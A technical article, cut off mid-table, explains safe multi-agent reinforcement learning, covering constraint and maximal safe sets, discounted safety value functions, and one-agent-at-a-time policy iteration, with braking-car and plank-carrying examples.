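# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning in states whose safety cannot be certified

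## What it means for a team of learning agents to be safe

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (robots, vehicles or programs) learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Its safe variant adds limits that the whole system must respect while the agents pursue their task, such as a minimum distance between cars or an altitude band for drones. The subject draws on reinforcement learning and control theory, where "safe" does not always mean the same thing. Much of what follows concerns states from which some joint behaviour would avoid every future violation, but for which the learning method has found no such behaviour. The method also offers no way to distinguish these states from ones where a violation is unavoidable.

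### States, actions and joint policies

In reinforcement learning, the *state* of a system, written x, is everything about its present that affects its future. For a car on a straight road, the state can be just its speed and its distance to the next obstacle. At each time step the agent picks an *action* u, and the *dynamics* f determine the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). In many problems the next state is partly random, but most of the theory below leaves chance out. The agent also receives a *reward* r(x, u), a number that is high when the task goes well.

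A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from state x onward if it keeps to that policy:

V^π(x) = E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + … ], starting from x₀ = x.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives these definitions under their standard name, the *Markov decision process*. Learning means searching for a policy with a high value, usually by trying actions in a simulator and doing more of what worked.

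With n agents, the action becomes a *joint action* u = (u₁, …, uₙ), with one component per agent, and the *joint policy* π = (π₁, …, πₙ) consists of each agent's policy. The next state depends on the whole joint action, so no agent can judge its own action in isolation. For example, a lane change can be harmless or fatal depending on what the car in the next lane does at the same moment. Kushwaha and colleagues list this coupling among the difficulties that multi-agent settings add to the single-agent ones.

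In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) study what they call a state-wise-constrained cooperative Markov game. "Cooperative" means that all agents share one reward function. "State-wise-constrained" means that the agents must meet a safety requirement in every state they visit. The requirement is written as h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a constraint function of the state x. Several requirements can be combined into one by taking the minimum of their constraint functions. For example, if ten drones must all stay at least 2 m apart, h is the smallest of their 45 pairwise distances minus 2 m.

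Such agents usually train together but act separately. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts multi-agent methods into those that pool information in both training and use, in neither, or in training only. The last kind, centralized training for decentralized execution, is the most common. Its training algorithm can use anything the simulator offers, including the other agents' policies or an estimate of the joint value. Once training ends, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent has only its own history of observations and actions to go on. In Li and Azizan's theory, however, every individual policy takes the full state as its input, so the agents lack no information about the state. The remaining difficulty is finding individual policies that are compatible with one another.

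### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The traditional way to write safety into reinforcement learning is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step carries a cost c(x, u) alongside the reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the policy must keep the expected total under a limit d:

E[ c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + … ] ≤ d.

Suppose two warehouse robots cross the same junction once per run, each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit on the average cost per run is 0.05, with no discounting. If the robots collide 20 times in 1,000 runs, the average cost is 0.02, so the joint policy satisfies its safety constraint despite the collisions.

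Discounting can widen the gap. If γ is 0.99 and every run ends with the robots colliding at step 500, the discounted cost is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. This is less than a seventh of the same limit, so the policy passes even though it always ends in a crash.

A limit on an average still gives some protection. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. So a limit of 0.05 on that expected number, without discounting, keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5 percent. Once the limit reaches 1, the bound is no longer useful, because no probability exceeds 1.

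Common test conditions lie well beyond that point. Safety Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes their costs as arising from contact with hazards, leaving safe regions or exceeding a speed limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs its navigation tasks for 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also begins its comparison by checking whether the expected cost is below 25. The scale of the cost differs between tasks, but where each violating step adds 1, a policy could break the rule about 24 times in every run and still satisfy the constraint.

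The stricter alternative is to require h(xₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods for this version, which applies a hard limit to each transition separately. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples that require such a limit. A robot arm whose motor exceeds its torque limit once may suffer permanent damage, and a drone that drops below its minimum altitude once may hit the ground. In other applications, such as resource allocation, it is natural to count the cost of a whole trajectory, as Gu, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A drone's battery use can also be treated this way, since it does not need to stay below the average in every second of the flight.

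Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that setting the limit to zero turns the cumulative constraint into an every-step one. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero leaves no room for any violation. However, Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can lead to very poor reward. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the total budget and, during operation, converts whatever is left of it into a limit on the next action. Li and Azizan adopt the every-step constraint itself and criticise earlier multi-agent methods built on average cost for giving no assurance that holds at all times.

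### Allowed and already doomed

When a constraint must hold at every step, a state may satisfy it now but leave the agents no way to satisfy it later. This problem can go unnoticed when the constraint applies only to an average.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall that spans the whole road, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s each second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 400/10 = 40 m. If the wall is 30 m ahead and h(x) is the distance to it, then h is 30 and the constraint is satisfied. But even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. The constraint is satisfied at every moment before the impact, although no available action can prevent the collision.

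The wall has to span the road because a driver can steer around a small obstacle. LaValle (2020) makes this point in *The region of inevitable collision*, which defines the region as the set of states from which a collision will eventually occur whatever the robot does. He calls a robot in such a state "doomed". The same car needs 10 m to stop at 10 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s, so tripling its speed makes the region in front of the wall nine times as deep. At very low speeds the region almost disappears, and for a machine without momentum it contains only the states in which the machine is already touching the obstacle.

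LaValle gives two further examples. A car that cannot reverse and drives into a dead-end alley is stuck but not doomed, because it can stop and stay there. An aeroplane that flies into a network of narrow caves is doomed if no sequence of turns avoids the rock. In that case, an aeroplane still outside is also doomed if it can no longer avoid the entrance. Looking a short distance ahead may therefore not be enough, because the last moment at which a different choice would have helped can come long before the violation.

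In robotics, a doomed state is usually called an *inevitable collision state*, and *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines the term for both fixed and moving obstacles. In a team, the other agents are moving obstacles that the joint policy also controls. Suppose two cars with the brakes described above are driving toward each other on a single-lane road, each at 20 m/s, and are 90 m apart. If both brake fully at once, they use 80 m and stop 10 m apart. If only one brakes, they crash. At 90 m, then, some joint policy keeps the pair safe for ever, but neither driver can ensure this alone. At 70 m, no joint policy can prevent a crash, because the cars need 80 m to stop.

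### The sets and their names

Control theory makes these distinctions precise by defining sets of states. The *constraint set* contains the states the system is currently allowed to be in, those with h(x) ≥ 0. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of allowed states in which every state has a joint action that keeps the system in the set, so some joint policy can keep it there forever. The constraint set is usually not controlled invariant, as the car at 30 m shows. The set of states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall is controlled invariant, because the car can keep its brakes on.

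The union of any two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because the agents can follow the first set's policy from states in the first set and the second set's policy from the remaining states. There is therefore a largest such set, the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some joint policy avoids all violations. A *doomed state* is one from which every joint policy eventually violates the constraint. For the car, the maximal safe set consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10.

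Few systems have such a curve. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, and engineers often check only whether one particular manoeuvre works from the current state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods of this type. They start from a *backup policy*, such as braking to a stop, and a small controlled invariant set that the policy is known to keep the system inside, such as the states in which a car is stationary. The *recoverable set* consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the small set within a given time without leaving the constraint set. The policy can then keep the system in the small set, so the system can stay safe indefinitely from any recoverable state.

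Both the manoeuvre and the time allowed affect the size of this set. A backup policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m and eight seconds to stop a car from 20 m/s. If the calculation covers only five seconds, no car at 20 m/s is recoverable under that policy, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. The table gives the limits for a calculation that covers eight seconds or more.

| Set | Condition for membership | Distance to the wall at 20 m/s |
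|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | The state satisfies the constraint now | 0 m or more |
| Maximal safe set | Some policy avoids all violations from here on | 40 m or more |
| Recoverable set, gentle braking | The backup policy stops the car in time | 80 m or more |
| Set of stationary cars | The car is already standing still | None |

Each set in the table contains the sets below it. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that the recoverable set is controlled invariant and lies between the small set and the constraint set. By definition, the recoverable set also lies inside the maximal safe set, because if a specific policy avoids all violations, then some policy does.

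Learning adds another set, the *identified safe set*. While the agents train, they can maintain a *safety policy*, a joint policy trained only to avoid violations. The identified safe set contains the states from which the safety policy they have learned avoids all violations. Its boundary is marked by a learned safety value function, whose sign indicates whether the policy will ever violate the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) states the corresponding result for a single agent exposed to worst-case disturbances, where any safety policy's safe set lies inside the maximal one, which lies inside the constraint set. The identified safe set and a recoverable set need not contain each other. Gentle braking stops the car from 100 m but not from 60 m, whereas a well-trained safety policy may stop it from 60 m and a poorly trained one may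 crash even from 100 m.

Authors have called nearly all of these sets "safe". Kim and colleagues use "safe set" for the plain constraint set and "implicit safe set" for the recoverable set. In the work on safety indices that Yang and colleagues summarise, "safe set" means a controlled invariant set. The maximal safe set is also called the maximal controlled invariant set or the viability kernel; *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates it to keep robots out of inevitable collision states. The meaning varies because people want to know different things. Someone labelling states by hand asks whether anything is wrong now, a control theorist asks whether anything must go wrong later, and an engineer with a backup manoeuvre asks whether that manoeuvre will work. Gu and colleagues collect five definitions of safety from the literature, including never reaching a state that a human has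 labelled unsafe and being able to return to every state already visited. A car that has just passed a one-way sign could meet the first of these definitions but not the second if it has no way back.

From here on, a state is "allowed" if it lies in the constraint set, and "recoverable" always refers to a named backup policy. "Safe" on its own means that a state lies in the maximal safe set. A *safe but uncertified* state lies in the maximal safe set but outside the identified safe set.

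### Feasible states and feasible policies

Whether a state is safe depends on the system, but whether a particular policy keeps it safe also depends on that policy. Yang and colleagues build their theory on this distinction and apply it to partly trained policies, which earlier work on feasibility in control theory did not cover.

The task's constraint is that h(x) ≥ 0 at every real step, indefinitely. This is hard to compute with, so designers train or plan with a substitute that covers finitely many steps, such as "no collision within the next n steps". Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the substitute from there, even if the substitute is badly chosen. The car at 30 m is initially feasible for any lookahead shorter than two seconds, which shows how little the property guarantees.

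*Endless feasibility* is the property that matters in the long run. A state is endlessly feasible if the controller can never reach a dead end from it, whichever permitted choices it makes. The definition covers all permitted choices because the controller chooses among them based on reward, and the most reckless choice may have the highest reward. A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if it satisfies the substitute there and in every state it goes on to visit. All the states where this holds form the policy's own feasible region.

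Two theorems connect these regions with the sets above. First, the union of the endlessly feasible states under every possible substitute constraint equals the maximal safe set, which contains the states from which some policy satisfies the real constraint for ever. Second, the feasible region of any policy lies inside that set. A state is therefore safe if any policy succeeds from it, but when a policy fails, either the state is unsafe or the policy is bad.

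Yang and colleagues illustrate this with their own braking-car example. The car can decelerate at up to 10 m/s², each time step lasts 0.1 s, and the reward penalises braking, so a controller that maximised only reward would never brake. The dynamics are simple enough that a formula gives the boundary of the maximal safe set, and the experimenters can compare every controller with that boundary by starting a run from each state.

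Their first controller replans at each step over a short horizon, requiring that no collision occur in the next n steps. With n = 2, a fifth of a second, the car crashes from many states inside the maximal safe set because the constraint doesn't require it to brake early enough. The short constraint also classifies some states as feasible even though a crash from them is unavoidable. With n = 10, both errors nearly disappear. This agrees with another of their theorems, that weaker substitute constraints of this kind make more states look feasible at first but leave fewer feasible in the end.

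Here the planner solves its problem fully at every step, so the constraint causes the failure. The reinforcement learning runs show the other source of failure, an undertrained policy. With the ten-step constraint held fixed, the policy's feasible region is small after 10 training iterations, and cars that start fast leave the maximal safe set and crash. The region then grows steadily, and by iteration 10,000 it is close to the planner's. A car can therefore crash early in training but stop in time later from the same starting state, because the policy has changed.

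It is less clear how far this carries over to harder problems, since the car has only two state variables and known dynamics. The steady growth is also partly due to the training rule, which pursues reward only inside the current feasible region and tries to reduce danger outside it. An earlier paper had proved that the region never shrinks under this rule. Yang and colleagues also test a unicycle that steers around an obstacle. They have no formula for the safety function they need there, so they approximate it with a neural network. They acknowledge that such approximations often lack formal guarantees, and that in systems with many dimensions nobody can test feasibility by checking every state.

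Their examples also have a single agent, which can in principle compare all its own actions. A team would have to compare joint actions. Li and Azizan avoid this by improving one agent's policy at a time, but the search may then converge to a safety policy that covers only part of the maximal safe set. After the search converges, each state is in the identified safe set, outside the maximal safe set, or safe but uncertified. The learned safety values alone do not allow the agents to tell the last two kinds apart, and further training by the same procedure will not change that.

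## A value function that measures safety

Because the sign of the safety value function decides which states count as identified safe, errors in a learned version become errors in that set. For a joint policy π, Li and Azizan define the function as

Vₕ(x) = inf over t ≥ 0 of γ^(t+1) · h(xₜ), starting from x₀ = x,

where the team follows π at every step. The infimum, "inf", is the smallest of the terms or, if they approach a limit from above without reaching it, that limit. The discount factor γ again lies between 0 and 1, but it is separate from the one for rewards.

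Multiplying h(xₜ) by a power of γ doesn't change its sign. If h(xₜ) is at least 0 at every step, the infimum is therefore at least 0 too. If h(xₜ) is negative at even one step, however distant, the infimum is negative. So Vₕ(x) ≥ 0 holds exactly when the team never violates the constraint, regardless of γ. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) contains a similar result for systems that must reach a target without a violation, where value functions with different discounts all define the same set of states.

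### The recursion

Nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one, so the definition has to be turned into a relation between neighbouring states. Separating the first term from the rest gives

Vₕ(x) = min{ γ·h(x₀), inf over t ≥ 1 of γ^(t+1) · h(xₜ) }.

The terms in the second entry are the ones that define Vₕ(x₁), each multiplied by one more γ. The second entry is therefore γ·Vₕ(x₁), and

Vₕ(x) = γ · min{ h(x), Vₕ(x′) }, where x′ = f(x, π(x)) is the next state.

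Suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 2, 1 and −1 on the first three steps, then 3 on every later step. The value after the violation is 0, as explained below. Working backwards from there gives a value of 0.9 · (−1) = −0.9 for the state with h = −1, −0.81 for the state before it, and −0.729 for the starting state.

An ordinary value function adds up discounted rewards, whereas this one takes the minimum of the discounted values of h. If h were a reward, the same trajectory would be worth 2 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 21.87, or about 24, with the long safe stretch afterwards outweighing the one violation. With a minimum, later safety can't make up for an earlier violation. But the minimum depends only on the worst discounted moment, so it doesn't show how many other violations there were.

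Li and Azizan extend the definition to random dynamics by taking the infimum over every trajectory that can occur. A one-in-a-million chance of collision then makes the value negative, just as a guaranteed collision does.

### Why the definition includes a discount

Without discounting, the recursion would read Vₕ(x) = min{ h(x), Vₕ(x′) }. If h never falls below −50, a function that equals −100 in every state satisfies this equation, although it classifies every state as unsafe. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh et al., 2018) uses such constant functions to show that the undiscounted equation has false solutions. An algorithm can still find the right solution, but it has to start from Vₕ = h.

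When γ is below 1, the recursion has only one solution. If two guesses for Vₕ differ by at most D in any state, applying the right-hand side of the recursion to both changes only the second entry of the minimum from one guess to the other. Changing one entry by at most D changes the minimum by at most D, and multiplying by γ reduces that bound to γD. An update that always reduces the largest difference between two guesses to at most a fixed fraction of its previous value, with that fraction below 1, is a *contraction*. Repeating it leads to the same function from any starting point, which *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes as forgetting an incorrect initial guess.

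The initial error shrinks more slowly as γ approaches 1. Reducing it to below 1 percent of its original size takes 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. Methods that look ahead only a bounded number of steps, such as the one in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), don't need the discount to converge.

### The value of one policy and the best possible value

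Everything so far concerns one fixed policy. The *optimal* safety value is the highest that any joint policy achieves, and it satisfies

Vₕ*(x) = γ · min{ h(x), max over u of Vₕ*(f(x, u)) }.

For the car at 20 m/s, now 60 m from the wall, gentle braking has a negative safety value, but the optimal value Vₕ* is not negative because full braking stops the car in time. The states where Vₕ* ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, and all other states are doomed. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction for one agent facing an adversary, but without discounting.

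The recursion and the contraction argument hold for any number of agents, because a joint policy picks one joint action in each state, just as a single agent would. But the maximum in the optimal equation is taken over all joint actions, and their number grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions to compare in every state, whereas evaluating a fixed policy requires only one next state. Li and Azizan therefore evaluate one joint policy at a time, and the difficulties specific to teams arise when they try to improve it.

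### Every safe state has the value zero

If h is bounded and the team stays safe for ever from x, the definition gives x a value of exactly 0. Li and Azizan don't state this, but it follows because every term γ^(t+1)·h(xₜ) is at least 0 and the terms shrink toward 0 as γ^(t+1) does, so their infimum is 0. A car parked 40 m from the wall therefore has the same value as a car parked 1 cm from it.

So the function gives no safety margin inside the safe set. Outside it, the values are negative but can be tiny. At γ = 0.9, a violation with h = −1 that is 100 steps ahead gives a value of about −0.00002. The exact function distinguishes this from 0, but a neural network accurate to 0.01 can't, and it can miss any violation of this size that is 43 or more steps away.

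Raising γ to 0.99 makes distant violations easier to detect but also lets errors accumulate. If a learned function satisfies the recursion to within δ in every state, the contraction argument guarantees only that it is within δ/(1 − γ) of the true function. For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, so an error within it could hide a violation with h = −0.1, however near or far the violation is.

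For high-dimensional systems, Li and Azizan train two safety value networks and include a state in the identified safe set only if both estimates are at least 0. This is cautious, but it can exclude many safe states whose true value is 0. If the two networks' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one estimate would be negative in three quarters of these states. Li and Azizan's convergence proofs assume finitely many states and exact values, so they don't cover these errors.

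### A form that keeps the margin

A more common form of the recursion comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, and has an additional term:

Vₕ(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ · min{ h(x), Vₕ(x′) }.

This is also a contraction. If h stays at 1 forever, the value is 1, and if h stays at 0.01, the value is 0.01, so the value preserves the margin. Li and Azizan leave the term out for simplicity and say that their method extends to forms that include it. But a state can be safe under one form and unsafe under the other.

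Suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 1 now and −0.1 at every later step. The next state has the value −0.1, so the current one has 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−0.1) = +0.01. This positive value classifies the state as safe, although a violation follows one step later. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. Under this interpretation, the error arises because the episode ends before the violation with a probability of 0.1, and the large margin in that case outweighs the small violation that occurs otherwise.

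| h along the trajectory | Smallest h | Discounted minimum, γ = 0.9 | With added term, γ = 0.9 | With added term, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 for ever | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 for one step, then −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.081 | +0.01 | −0.089 |
| 1 for ten steps, then −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.031 | +0.616 | +0.005 |

As γ approaches 1, the value with the added term approaches the smallest h on the trajectory, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) also points out. The error in any particular state eventually disappears, but no fixed γ works for every state. If h is 1 for k steps and −0.1 afterwards, the value is 1 − 1.1·γᵏ. This is negative only if the violation is at most 9 steps away at γ = 0.99, or at most 95 steps away at γ = 0.999.

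The errors also all overestimate safety. The value with the added term is never below the smallest h on the trajectory, so it never rejects a state from which the policy stays safe, but it can accept one from which the policy fails. Hsu and colleagues note that this form does not guarantee a conservative answer. Their equation does, because it also requires the system to reach a target, so an episode that ends before the system gets there counts as a failure.

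Akametalu and colleagues had already identified the problem. Discounting should make distant moments matter less, but inside a minimum it pulls positive margins toward 0, which makes distant safe moments look like the worst ones. To correct this, they subtract an upper bound L from h before discounting and add it back afterwards. With L = 1, the example above again gives +0.01.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) returns to discounting the minimum directly. It proves that in continuous time this keeps the sign exact and still yields a contraction, and it criticises the shifted version for changing what the value means. These results don't restore the margin for a system that must stay safe for ever. Over a finite horizon some of the margin remains, but only about 0.005 is left after 50 steps with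 h = 1 and γ = 0.9.

### From grids to neural networks

The safety value function comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can be steered into or kept out of. In continuous time, the optimal safety value solves a partial differential equation. The standard method places a grid over the state space, sets the value at each grid point to h, and repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of h and the best value reachable in one short time step. If a disturbance such as wind affects the system, the method assumes the worst one at every step.

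The result can be very accurate, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, five variables need 10 billion grid points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. Even a small team can reach that limit, since three cars in a single lane, each with a position and a speed, already have six variables.

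Fisac and colleagues replaced the grid with reinforcement learning. The discount provides the contraction that standard algorithms such as Q-learning rely on, so the learner can update the value from sampled transitions instead of visiting every grid point. They compared the learned safe sets with analytic and numerical solutions in small problems, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. All of these were single-agent problems.

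For the larger systems there is no exact solution to compare against. *From Global to Local* (2026) warns that learned reachability values can classify unsafe regions as safe. Its method uses the learned policy only inside a region that has passed a probabilistic check, and otherwise switches to a fallback controller that uses a model of the system. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, designs its networks so that errors can never place a state already occupied by an obstacle in the predicted safe set. That set could still include states where a collision has not yet happened but is inevitable, and the extent of this error is unknown.

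As one repair, the dissertation suggests subtracting an error bound from the learned value. This works only if safe states can have values above the threshold for certification. In Li and Azizan's form, all safe states have the value 0, so subtracting any positive bound would leave no certified states.

### Repairing or bypassing a learned value

In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) start from a flawed value function and correct it with the grid method. They call a state a *false positive* if the function labels it safe but it lies outside the maximal safe set. Their algorithm RefineCBF updates the whole grid, and if it converges, no false positives remain. Before it converges, the set of states labeled safe can temporarily gain new unsafe states, so a more cautious version first shrinks this set until it is controlled invariant and then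 lets it grow.

A faster algorithm, HJ-Patch, updates only grid points near the boundary whose values may still need to fall. The number of false positives never rises, and when the algorithm converges, it finds the largest controlled invariant set inside the original one. But HJ-Patch can only remove states from the original set, so it cannot recover safe states that the original function left uncertified, whereas RefineCBF can recover some of them.

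Tonkens and colleagues tested HJ-Patch and RefineCBF on a simulated wheeled robot with four state variables that detected obstacles with a short-range laser sensor. The value function updated one to three times per second as the robot drove. With HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, the robot avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs, and the researchers suspect a communication delay caused the collision in the tenth. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to keep up. Recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. Taking the minimum of value functions computed separately for each obstacle also led to collisions. The guarantees assume a fixed environment and don't bound the convergence time. The grid still limits the methods to fewer than six state variables, and they use a single controller.

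*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) bases safety on a backup policy's recoverable set, the states from which that policy safely reaches a small controlled invariant set, rather than on a learned value. Only the small set needs certifying, and a simple linear controller provably keeps the system there. The backup policy is trained to reach it quickly, with a value of βᴺ, where β is between 0 and 1, if it arrives safely in N steps, and 0 if it never does. During operation, the system simulates the backup policy from the current state, and a safety filter adjusts the task policy's action so that safe arrival remains possible. A badly trained backup policy makes the recoverable set smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

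Both test tasks are designed so that following the target path exactly would be unsafe. In one, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 m to each side. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables must stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises above it. Over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, the method was safe in every episode of both tasks. Two standard methods that limit average cost were safe in 30.0 and 64.2 percent of the driving episodes. Heavily penalising violations also gave 100 percent safety in the driving task, but with about twice the sideways tracking error.

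In a separate test with a longer simulation horizon, the vehicle's recoverable set covered 98.18 percent of the maximal safe set on one cross-section, at a speed of 5 m/s. The maximal safe set could be computed on a grid because the vehicle has only three state variables. The evidence on coverage is weaker for the quadrotor, where the learned backup policy recovered from 84 percent of the task-relevant states, compared with 60 percent for a hand-designed policy. The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics and a start inside the recoverable set. Yun and colleagues prove and test it for only one agent.

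*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin inside the safe set. A *control barrier function* is a function of the state whose rate of decrease is limited so that the state never leaves a safe set. The paper proves that the exact undiscounted safety value is a control barrier function on the whole maximal safe set, even under the worst allowed disturbance. A filter can then require, for instance, that the value fall by no more than 10 percent per step, which slows the system down well before it reaches the boundary. If the value were 0 in every safe state, this rule would only require that the next value not be negative.

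Oh and colleagues trained the value network against an opponent that chooses the disturbance. On a pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched one computed on a grid. They also tested a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables while the opponent pushed it with forces of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38 percent with a filter that intervened only when the predicted value turned negative, and in 16 percent without a filter. They attribute part of the gap between the two filters to the second one's last-minute intervention, which amplifies errors in the learned value. Fifty safe trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The proof covers only the exact value, while training uses the discounted form with the added term, so the learned function needs separate verification.

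This game also has one controller playing against an adversary. Treating teammates as adversaries would be safe but overly cautious. In the earlier example of two oncoming cars 90 m apart, neither car's controller could certify the state as safe if it had to assume the worst about the other car.

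## Searching for a safe joint policy one agent at a time

In the example of two oncoming cars 90 m apart, a method that controls both cars can find the solution in which both brake. Li and Azizan search for such joint behaviour with *policy iteration*, a standard procedure that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The recursion for Vₕ provides the evaluation, so only the improvement step remains.

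### Comparing joint actions or single actions

An exact improvement step looks in every state x for the joint action u that maximises

γ · min{ h(x), Vₕ(f(x, u)) },

where Vₕ belongs to the current joint policy. If each of n agents has C actions, the step has to compare Cⁿ joint actions. If the agents instead choose one after another, each comparing only its own C actions while the others' choices stay fixed, C·n comparisons are enough. With five actions and ten agents, that is 50 comparisons instead of 9,765,625. With twenty agents it is 100 instead of about 95 trillion.

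The full search takes a lot of computation because the problem itself is hard. *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (Bauso and Pesenti, 2012) studies teams whose members each make a yes-or-no decision and share a quadratic cost. Even for these teams, finding the best joint decision is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the team's size.

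The saving applies to each state separately, so it doesn't help with the number of states, which also grows exponentially with the team.

### The algorithm

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, developed one-agent-at-a-time policy iteration for ordinary costs, which add up over time. Li and Azizan apply the same idea to the safety value, which takes a minimum instead. Starting from any joint safety policy, their algorithm repeats three steps:

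1. Compute the safety value function Vₕ of the current joint policy.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Go through the agents in that order. In every state x, agent i switches to the action uᵢ that maximises γ · min{ h(x), Vₕ(f(x, (uᵢ, u₋ᵢ))) }, where u₋ᵢ stands for the latest actions of all the other agents.

Each agent responds to the new choices of the agents before it in the order and the old choices of those after it. The function Vₕ stays the same until every agent has had its turn, and then the next round recomputes it.

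An agent keeps its current action if that action ties for the best. Ties are common because every next state from which the team stays safe has the value 0. They also arise when the present violation is at least as bad as any that would follow. For example, if h(x) is −3 and γ is 0.9, every action that leads to a value of −3 or higher scores −2.7. An agent may therefore keep an action that causes further violations even when another action would cause none.

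The agents have to update in turn, because simultaneous updates can make the joint policy worse. Bertsekas gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. If both start at 0 and update simultaneously, each switches to 1 on the assumption that the other will stay at 0, and the cost rises from 1 to 2. If they update in turn, the first switches to 1, the second takes that choice into account and stays at 0, and the cost falls to 0.

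### Why the values never fall

Each agent can keep its current action, so its turn never lowers the quantity it maximises. Once every agent has had its turn, following the new joint policy for one step and then returning to the old one is therefore at least as safe, from every state, as following the old policy throughout.

The argument extends from one step to all steps by applying the new policy's recursion to the old values, which lowers none of them. Higher values for the next states can never produce a lower value for the present one, so applying the recursion again can't lower any value either. Because the recursion is a contraction, repeating it converges to the new policy's true values. The new policy is therefore at least as safe as the old one from every state, and the identified safe set never shrinks during the search.

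With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many joint policies. Under the tie-breaking rule, an agent changes an action only if the change strictly raises a value, so the search can't return to an earlier policy and has to stop. Bertsekas shows, for problems stated in terms of costs, that without such a rule the policies may cycle, although their values still converge.

When the search stops, no agent can gain by changing its action in a single state. This means no agent can gain by changing its actions in several states at once either. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem whose optimal safety value is the only solution to an equation, and the current values already solve that equation.

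This gives Li and Azizan's theorem that, with exact values, the search converges to a *person-by-person optimum*, a joint safety policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. Because all the agents share one objective, this is also a Nash equilibrium. It may not be the *team optimum*, the best joint policy.

### Two robots, a plank and a post

Suppose two robots are carrying a plank toward a post. The constraint holds now, with h = 1, and each robot can turn or go straight. If both turn, they pass the post and stay safe forever. If neither turns, the plank jams against the post and h is −1 from the next step on. If only one turns, the plank twists and wedges more tightly, and h is −2 from then on.

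Let γ be 0.9. If neither robot turns, the next state has the value 0.9 · (−1) = −0.9, so the present state has the value 0.9 · min{1, −0.9} = −0.81. The same calculation gives −1.62 if only one robot turns and 0 if both do.

| Safety value now | Robot 2 turns | Robot 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
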